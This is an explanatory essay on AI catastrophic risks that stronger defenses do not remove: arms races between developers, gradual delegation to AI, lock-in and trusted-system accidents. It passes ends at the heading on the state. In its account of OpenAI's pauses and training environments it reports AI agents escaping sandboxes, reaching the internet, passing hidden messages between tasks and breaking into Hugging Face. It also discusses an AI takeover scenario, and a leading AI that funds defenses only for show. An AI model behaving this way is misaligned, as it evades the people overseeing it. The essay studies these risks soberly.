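# Catastrophic AI risks that defensive hardening does not address

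## What strong defenses stop, and what they assume

Defensive hardening means making targets harder to attack without trying to control who the attackers are. The targets may be computers, human bodies, power grids or a country's public debate. Hardening is one answer to the common fear that a malicious person with a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system, or an AI system that has escaped anyone's control, could break into critical computers, release an engineered virus or seize power by force. It may be impossible to keep such capabilities from every dangerous person or AI system, but who has them matters less if the targets are strong enough.

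Some of the catastrophes that researchers associate with AI could happen without a break-in, a virus or a coup. Companies may cut their safety work to stay ahead of one another. Governments and firms may hand decisions to AI systems, one convenient step at a time, until nobody can take them back. To judge whether events like these could still be catastrophic if defenders stopped nearly every attack, one first has to know what strong defenses do.

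### The price of an attack

Researchers usually describe the strength of defenses using the offense-defense balance, a term from strategic and military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that are slow to update their cyber defenses, defines it as the comparative investment each side needs to win. A domain is defense-dominant when defenders need to invest much less than attackers.

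In a hypothetical example, a hospital spends $20,000 a year protecting its patient records, and a criminal gang would have to spend $100,000 to break in. If the gang expects a ransom of $60,000, it will leave the hospital alone. Then a new AI tool makes software flaws easy to find, and the cost of breaking in drops to $10,000. The cost ratio has shifted from five to one in the hospital's favor to two to one against it, and the gang can make $50,000. If the hospital first uses the same tool to find and repair flaws in its own software, the cost of a break-in may rise back to $100,000 or more. A foreign intelligence service that values the records at $500,000 will still pay that. Defense-dominance describes the relative costs of attack and defense, so some attacks will succeed even in a very well defended world where nearly all of them fail.

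The term "offense-defense balance" has other meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including the extent of the damage and the difficulty of acting. It concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it toward defense either way. That is sensible policy advice, but it is less helpful for understanding what the world would look like if the push succeeded.

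The balance between offense and defense varies by domain, and the evidence does not show defense ahead in all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more generally that exploiting one existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending everything. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI does not. But Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that extra investment by both parties tends to help the attacker when overall spending is low and the defender when it is high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that this benefits only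 the organizations that spend the money.

### Defensive acceleration

The best-known program for shifting the balance toward defense is d/acc (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He objected both to calls to speed up every technology and to plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power". He proposes speeding up technologies that make protection easier, with a preference for those that need no central authority to run them. Part of his argument is political. When defense is easy, people have less need of a strong protector, and a would-be protector has less of an excuse to take power. He argues that Switzerland can leave so much power with its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade.

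Buterin divides defense into four kinds: physical, biological, cyber and information. Physical defense includes missile shields, but he thinks infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break is more important. Biological defense covers air filters, ultraviolet light that disinfects a room, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that any well-equipped clinic could make from open instructions. He separates cyber from information defense by how hard it is, in principle, to agree on who the attacker is. Reasonable people agree when a thief empties someone's digital wallet, so the remedies (secure chips, programs that run in isolation, cryptography) are cyber defense. Information defense covers cases where they often disagree, such as a post that spreads a contested claim. His favorite example is Community Notes, a system on Twitter that displays corrections when users from across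 the political spectrum approve of them.

In 2023 Buterin conceded that none of this yet dealt with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *d/acc* (2025) he partly filled this gap by asking how an AI would take over the world and matching each route to a defense: cyber defense if it hacks our computers, biological defense if it creates a super-plague, and information defense if it persuades people to trust it or to distrust each other. He matched no route to physical defense. He also proposed liability rules and a way of pausing AI hardware, but only as temporary measures to gain time.

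The earlier essay describes one more route, which does not fit the scheme because it doesn't require anyone to hack or infect anyone else. Buterin wrote that in a universe with any degree of competition, civilizations that let machines take charge would outperform those whose humans insist on staying in control. He thought humans would then end up as something like pets, and that this would be very hard to escape. As a remedy, he hoped to join human minds and AI closely together, beginning with brain-computer interfaces, which is not a defense in the ordinary sense.

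### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a large current attempt at hardening. On 7 April 2026 the AI company announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model to secure their own systems, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

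*Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand software flaws of high or critical severity, and that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. But of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, only 75 had patches, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In June, Anthropic extended the partnership to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On its public dashboard for open-source software, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 disclosed flaws on 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight.

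Critics think even this account is too favorable to the project. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's ledger of findings, which is separate from the dashboard's count. Garrity found 217 entries marked as fixed, only 15 of them since September. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, had looked into 34 of the 45 reports he received and judged that 19 described no vulnerability.

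The difference between Mozilla and the volunteers suggests that hardening goes quickly where the owner of the software has the staff to repair it and slowly where nobody does. Anthropic saw the same pattern among business customers, who used its tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. Glasswing is only partly hardening in the strict sense, though, because the defenders had a head start only while Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else. Withholding the model limits who can attack, which would be unnecessary if defenses were strong enough on their own.

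### Whether defense can win

Asking which risks remain after defense succeeds assumes that it can succeed, and researchers dispute this. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubted that well-behaved AI systems of human-level generality (AGIs) could protect the world from bad ones in many scenarios, partly because attack may be easier than defense and partly because people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, a dominant AI kills almost everyone with quiet-spreading biological weapons. Buterin answered in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a world with technology that advanced would also have far better defenses. By his rough figures, cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, instant testing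 and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it eighteenfold, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles from spreading. He also expects cybersecurity to favor defenders eventually, once developers can find every important bug before they release their code. He called these arguments speculative and said they hold only if the dominant AI does not control local security forces, cannot disable everyone's defenses by hacking, and has not persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, granted that slower progress in AI would leave more room for defensive technology, but he thinks that offense generally beats defense in this area and that a lead of even six months is probably too large to overcome. An untrustworthy AI in the lead could also fund defensive projects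 for show and neglect the ones that would stop it. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, replied that building physical infrastructure takes years in any case, so a six-month delay seemed tolerable. Buterin himself writes that defense is unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead, so much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the leading AI will be and whether any of its rivals will be trustworthy.

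### Acts that the owner has authorized

Suppose, though, that Buterin turns out to be right and that cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and armed seizures of power nearly always fail. There is a short argument that such a world could still come to grief:

1. Hardening raises the cost of acts that the target's owner has not authorized.
2. Some catastrophes consist only of authorized acts.
3. So hardening does not by itself prevent them.

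A defense that kept out the owner would be useless, so every defense has some way of letting the right people and programs through, such as a password, a permission or a signed update. An attack is a deliberate act against a target, one that the target's owner has not authorized and would resist. A trusted system, by contrast, is an AI system that the owner has given access and authority, so the defenses let it through.

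The argument depends mostly on the second step, and the damage to the ozone layer is a precedent for it. For decades manufacturers sold refrigerants and spray cans to willing customers, and the gases from these products thinned the ozone layer. There was no intruder for a firewall to catch. Buterin uses this example in *My techno-optimism* and attributes the ozone layer's recovery to deliberate action through international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. The people harmed by the thinner ozone layer had not authorized anything, so "authorized" in the second step has to be read narrowly, to mean only that the owners of the factories, products and machines permitted what was done with them.

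The first step also somewhat understates the value of hardening. Many defenses work whatever the cause of the harm. A filter that removes an engineered virus from indoor air also removes ordinary influenza, and a power grid that can survive sabotage has a better chance in a storm. Hardening can therefore limit some unintended damage if it arrives by a path that the defenses close. The argument is strongest when the harm arrives by a path that owners deliberately keep open because they want what comes through it.

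### Persuasion that people welcome

It is easy to distinguish an attack from an authorized act when someone uses a stolen password, but harder when someone is persuaded. A woman who likes her AI assistant and talks to it every day might ask its opinion on many things, including whether the government should regulate the company that makes it. After a year, she might have come to share the company's view and be glad that the assistant explained the issue so well.

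Buterin uses "attack" broadly, for acts that go against other people's interests and that they feel the need to react to. The assistant's influence may well go against the woman's interests, but she feels no need to react, so it is not an attack in this sense. It is not one under the narrower definition either, because she authorized the conversations and would not have resisted them. But authorization should count only if the owner would still give it after learning what the act is and whom it serves. A man who wires his savings to a con artist welcomed the phone call, but hardly anyone would say he authorized the theft, because he would have refused if he had known what was going on. By this test, the company attacked the woman if it secretly trained the assistant to win users over to its side and she would be furious to find out, but not if the assistant argued openly and she would not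 mind finding out.

This repair works in most cases, but it breaks down if long, skillful persuasion changes a person so much that she later approves of all of it, including the secret training. The only person in a position to object would then be someone the persuasion had already changed. It is unclear whether any definition of attack can settle this case.

Information defense has a similar problem in practice. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can analyze whatever a more powerful AI tells them. People who fear scams will install it, but those who enjoy being persuaded will first have to be talked into it. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand.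 A failure here would also undermine the other defenses, because locks can't stop an authorized person who trusts the wrong system from switching off the air filters or giving away the passwords.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot proposed in 2019 to sort AI risks into misuse, accident and structural risk. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others. In an accident, a system causes harm that the people responsible for it did not intend. Structural risk comes from the incentives and relations between actors, and can arise even if no one means harm and no system malfunctions. They worried that attention to misuse and accidents stops at the person or system that directly caused the harm, and overlooks the pressures that put that person or system in a position to cause it.

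Hardening mainly protects against misuse. It also helps against one kind of accident, in which an AI system escapes its owner's control and starts attacking things, because a firewall works the same way whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Efforts to measure how well a society could cope with AI have had a similar focus so far. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's resilience and tries them out on Australia, but develops them only for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, though it says the coverage should be broader. The indicators include how quickly organizations install patches and how large the stockpiles of medical supplies are. Australia could do well on both while its ministries handed their decisions to AI systems one by one.

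Four risks in particular could survive in a defended but undirected world. This is a defense-dominant world in which no coordinating actor (any body able to make many parties keep to a common limit) steers how AI is developed and used.

- In a race, each developer or state gains by moving faster and spending less on safety than its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to go slower together.
- Gradual delegation is the step-by-step, voluntary transfer of work and decisions from people to AI systems, and it may end in disempowerment, the state in which people can no longer direct resources or outcomes, whether or not anyone took that power by force.
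- Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes for values or power remain possible, and strong defenses may contribute to it by protecting whatever order is in place.
- An accident from a trusted system happens when an AI with legitimate access does great damage by mistake, and the defenses let it through because its owner told them to.

Races, gradual delegation and lock-in are structural risks, but none is wholly separate from attack today. A race between states can end in war, and a coup can lock in the rule of whoever carries it out. Strong defenses would prevent those outcomes, but states and companies could still try to outspend and outbuild one another, and could still use unsafe systems internally.

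## Races between rivals who are safe from attack

A company can lose its business to a competitor that never attacks its computers. If a rival releases a better AI model first, customers and investors may go to the rival, leaving the company with less money to catch up. Safety work makes catching up harder. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behavior takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to get ahead, and better security would not remove the temptation to do so.

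### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford University, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

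Each team has an enmity, *e*, which is how much it minds a rival's safe success. It values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. At enmity 0 it does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The teams never hack, rob or sabotage one another, so the model already describes rivals who are safe from attack.

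Suppose two teams know each other's capability and both have an enmity of 0.5. The leader's capability is 0.7 and the follower's is 0.5. If the leader chose total safety, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth only 0.5, so it would overtake. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.4, where overtaking stops being worthwhile. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower stays behind. The leader wins, and the probability of a disaster is 60 percent.

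In general, if the lead is Δ, the follower has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety is thus its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The results for a lead of 0.2 follow.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In these examples, the follower never builds anything, and the leader cuts its safety only because the follower could otherwise get ahead. Both teams value a disaster at 0, so neither team wants one.

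The size of the lead matters as much as the enmity. With a lead of only 0.05, a race with an enmity of 0.2 is no longer safe, and the probability of disaster is 75 percent. If spies can copy the leader's model, the leader loses its lead at once. Hardening its computers against theft could let it keep the lead and trade some of it for safety.

### Secrecy and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. They drew each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They then compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

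| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that does not know where it stands has to choose a level of safety to suit the average race, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut safety further. Knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in the table for two teams, but it can be safer when enmity and µ are both low.

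Extra teams usually add to the danger, partly because the second-best of five teams is likely to be closer to the best than the second-best of two. But they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a crowded race is unlikely to be weak. At enmity 0.5 and a µ of 4, for instance, the chance of disaster is 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two.

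These results seem to give strong cyber defenses a second benefit, since rivals who cannot spy on one another know less about how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that rivals need for an agreement. A later model supports this warning. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews the recent literature, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that choose how fast to advance when a disaster would hurt them both. Hidden capabilities made it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The two findings are compatible, since secrecy may help rivals who are going to race anyway but hinder those trying to slow down together.

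### What later models changed

The 2013 model assumes that each team makes one choice, the race has one winner, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) drops the first and last assumptions. Its teams go through many rounds of development, and in each round they either pay for safety precautions or skip them and move faster. The risk falls on the team that skips them. This fits a company whose faulty product ruins its reputation, but not an AI system that wrecks a whole region's power supply.

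*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience for the results, the danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. None of these requires anyone to fear an attack. The review also reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed, which is close to Armstrong's conclusion about the number of competitors.

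There is some evidence that people behave as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind chose it more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Their general appetite for risk did not by itself explain the pattern. In this experiment, more of the danger comes from the follower than in the 2013 model, where the follower only threatens to cut corners. However, the race was a game, and participants faced no real disaster.

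*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think and the risks greater, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If so, a well-informed developer would slow down out of self-interest. This is a reason for optimism only if developers believe it, and those with the most to gain from winning may be the hardest to convince.

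### When defenses make accidents milder

Fudenberg and Koh also found that a low risk of disaster can keep a race going forever, whereas a high risk rules out an endless race. This is a problem for defenders because hardening can limit the damage from some accidents, which gives teams less reason to avoid them.

*Racing to the Precipice* does not cover this case, but a small change to its model does. Suppose that better defenses make every disaster half as bad, so that each team values a disaster at 0.5 instead of 0, and that nothing else changes. Overtaking is then less frightening for the follower, so the leader has to halve its level of safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent, and the expected harm falls by only a third. At an enmity of 0.2, the defenses make everyone less safe, because the leader goes from choosing total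 safety to having an even chance of causing a disaster.

Real developers may not respond so precisely. Much of the harm from an accident would fall on strangers, and a developer that already gave them little thought will not change its plans much when they are better protected. But the example shows that a defense can reduce the harm from each accident and still increase the total harm.

### The security dilemma

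In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis gave what is still the best argument that strong defenses calm rivalries. He was writing about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less secure. They respond by arming, which makes the first state feel less secure than before, and two countries that only wanted to be left alone can end up in an arms race or a war.

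The dilemma is worse when attack is cheaper than defense. Suppose a state can offset each dollar of its neighbor's new weapons by spending 50 cents on its own. If the neighbor spends $100 million, the state needs to spend $50 million to feel as safe as before. The neighbor answers with $25 million, and the buildup ends at about $200 million in total. If it takes $1.25 to offset a dollar, each response is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. Jervis thought that when defense has a large enough advantage and states are of similar size, aggression becomes almost impossible and states no longer have to make survival their first concern.

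Jervis's main example was the First World War. In 1914 the European powers believed that a quick attack would win, so each had a reason to strike first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis argued that if the armies had known how strong defense was, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

In the race model, his argument amounts to the claim that strong defenses lower enmity. A state may mind a rival's success partly because it expects the rival to use its AI for conquest, and strong defenses remove that fear. Suppose a state's enmity is 0.9, of which 0.5 comes from fear of attack. With a lead of 0.2, removing the fear cuts the probability of disaster from 78 percent to 50 percent. Removing the fear may also be easier than most ways of making rivals like each other more.

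But in the same example the other 0.4 of enmity remains, and by itself it produces a disaster half the time. It might come from profit, prestige, or the fear that whoever is first will set the terms for everyone else. Jervis saw that states can count such things as part of their security. He quoted a French spokesman who in 1930 included the world's respect and the nation's economic interests in its security, and he thought that defining security this way almost automatically makes it competitive. He also expected states that could not use force to be less restrained in using other means, though he thought those means were rarely strong enough to threaten a great power's vital interests. Advanced AI could change that if it let one country's economy grow many times faster than another's.

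The rivalry between the United States and China is close to a real test of whether countries that are safe from attack still race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several views of it. One contributor, James Fearon, argues that advanced AI will not change the basic logic of nuclear weapons, so even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, both countries are already fairly safe from conquest, yet the editors expect their race to intensify. This suggests that much of their enmity has sources other than fear of conquest. The test is imperfect because leaders may feel less safe than they are. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. The generals of 1914,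 for example, misjudged whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Defenses would therefore calm a rivalry only if leaders knew that they were protected.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a quick and open race could be more stable, because she thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before human-level AI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. Miles Brundage disagrees. He thinks rivalry is already making companies cut corners, which could lead to accidents as well as war. Strong defenses would weaken Kreps's case, because a misjudgment is less dangerous if an attack would fail. They would do less to prevent the accidents Brundage worries about.

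Jervis's argument has little relevance to companies, because they do not fear invasion by their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and capital, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted in August 2026 that both were heading toward stock market listings. Their customers would also keep competing to automate their own work. One proposal aimed at the profit motive is a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to the 2013 model. Sharing these profits could reduce enmity between companies, as fortifications do between states, but it would have little effect on a team that mostly wants to be first.

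### How defense can feed a race

Jervis's second condition for peace was that states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress cannot be used to invade a neighbor, so building one alarms nobody. AI models are hard to classify this way. A model that finds flaws in software so that its owner can repair them can also find flaws in other people's software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defensive research is often dual-use, meaning that it can also help attackers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, write that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A government that sees a rival train a powerful model therefore has only the rival's word that the model is for defense.

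Defenders also have a reason to want the newest models. Project Glasswing depended on a model that was better than any available to the public. When OpenAI rebuilt the closed environments where it trains models, it had its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. A weaker model might have missed these flaws, and a stronger one might later have used them.

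People who want AI for defense can easily conclude that the defenders' side must stay ahead. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which new AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, include defense against cyber threats among the benefits of AI and call it imperative to keep building smarter systems. They also propose limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. Rival governments can both make the same case for speed even if neither is planning an attack.

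If every developer slowed down, attackers' models would also improve more slowly, and defenders would have more time to install patches, which is where Glasswing has had the most trouble. Only a developer that slows down alone has to worry about falling behind, so the defensive case for racing is weaker than it looks. The pressure to race might also fade if software ever becomes as free of bugs as Buterin expects, because newer models would find few new ones. Until then, the effort to make the world defense-dominant could help keep the race going.

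### OpenAI's two pauses

Developers do sometimes pause training. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company cited both the break-in and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

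In July, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the framework is voluntary and that in it OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and described the safeguards the model would have at release. Astra was on sale by September 11. Siddiqui (2026) reported that Astra used so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

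The second pause began after a smaller incident. On September 20 an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. On September 28 OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Training resumed on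 October 1 (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race model. A leading developer stopped some of its most valuable work twice in three months, and OpenAI said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. No competitor had agreed to stop at the same time. In August, Anthropic had just argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, The Next Web reported. The second pause is especially interesting because the incident behind it seems to have hurt nobody.

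But each pause lasted no more than about two weeks, and the company kept selling its products throughout. Such short pauses are consistent with the model, in which a leader can take some safety precautions, and more if its lead is larger. An outsider who sees a company pause therefore cannot tell whether it cares little about winning or is comfortably ahead. A better test would be whether a company pauses for several months while a rival is catching up, and OpenAI has not faced that test.

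Other companies have since moved in the same direction. On September 12 the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace, which *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described as a break with years of feuding. The Beijing newspaper reported that Anthropic had paused nonessential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in late November Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model until at least January. That delay is longer than either of OpenAI's, but it came after rivals had said they wanted to slow down, so it is weaker evidence of what a company would do alone. Restraint can also benefit a company commercially. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported critics' concern that a slowdown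 would entrench the largest developers just as smaller ones were trying to catch up.

Strong defenses also prevent the small disasters that make developers cautious. OpenAI's first pause followed a successful break-in at Hugging Face. If Hugging Face's defenses had held, OpenAI would have had one less reason to stop, and the public might never have heard of the incident. The second pause is somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's own monitoring detected the problem, but that only works for a company that pays for monitoring and acts on what it finds.

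### Clauses about competitors

Some developers have written down what they may do if their rivals are less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had changed and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, which applied if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding only a little to an existing risk. It said it would acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to regulate.

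The reasoning has some merit. If a careless developer has already released a dangerous system, a careful one that holds back gives up its influence and may prevent very little harm. But every developer can reason this way about the others, so each will keep its commitment only as long as it believes its rivals will keep theirs. Participants in the race experiment behaved similarly when they matched their choices to their opponent's previous choice.

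OpenAI's condition that it must stay more careful than its rival limits the damage. If two companies both followed such a rule, neither could use the other to justify weaker safeguards, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But if a third company that has made no promises cuts its safeguards, the other two may weaken theirs until they are only slightly stronger, so the least careful developer largely determines how careful the rest will be.

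The clauses can loosen only a company's voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers duties under laws such as the European Union's AI Act, notes that the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. If a competitor were careless, OpenAI might no longer be bound by those extra promises, but it would still have to obey the law.

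## Handing work and decisions to AI step by step

Competition affects the companies that use AI as well as those that build it. If a supermarket's rivals let AI choose their suppliers and set their prices more cheaply than any manager could, the supermarket will probably have to do the same or lose customers. Nobody has to cut corners on safety for this to happen, and the AI may do exactly what its makers promised. Yet Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a long series of such decisions could permanently deprive people of influence over their own civilization. They make six claims:

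1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
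4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to direct resources or outcomes, and may even be unable to feed themselves.

### Explicit and implicit control

People exercise explicit control through deliberate choices, such as voting out a government, boycotting a company, or going on strike. Implicit control works without anyone intending it. A car company may pay for a clinic in its factory town simply because sick workers can't build cars, and a dictator who lets his soldiers go hungry may lose power.

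Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control may matter more and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. The closest precedent they give is the rentier state, a country whose government gets its money from something like oil instead of taxes. Such governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. This may be because Norwegians still do the country's work and pay taxes, or because a people that already has political power can keep it.

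Retired people are another hard case for the argument. They do little paid work, but governments in rich democracies usually treat them well because they vote. This suggests that explicit control can protect people the economy does not need. However, retired people are also the parents of people the economy does need, and workers expect to retire themselves. It is unclear how well votes would protect a population in which hardly anyone was needed.

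### The economy

Payments for labor have made up around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. People therefore do much of the work and decide what most of it is for through what they buy. Someone can buy coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do something useful for others.

AI could replace people in both roles. An employer can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power and run it all night, and owes it no minimum wage. Automation can also speed up because people expect it. A student who thinks AI will be translating contracts by the time she graduates won't study translation, and companies that expect the same won't train translators. A few years later, a company that would prefer a human translator may struggle to find one.

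Suppose an economy produces $100 a year and pays $60 of it to workers. If the workers' share fell to $10 and nothing replaced it, they would lose five-sixths of their income, and businesses would have much less reason to make what workers want. Investments or government payments could make up the difference. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts that owning capital is enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

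People could lose economic influence without becoming poor. If workers' share of total income fell from 60 to 10 percent while the economy grew sixfold, their wages would buy as much as before, but they would direct a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could be hard to notice because the economy would be growing strongly and nobody's standard of living would have to fall.

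In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI companies also need land and energy, and they might be able to pay more for them than families can. If rents and heating bills rose tenfold in the example above, many families could not pay them, even if films and medical advice had become almost free.

### The state

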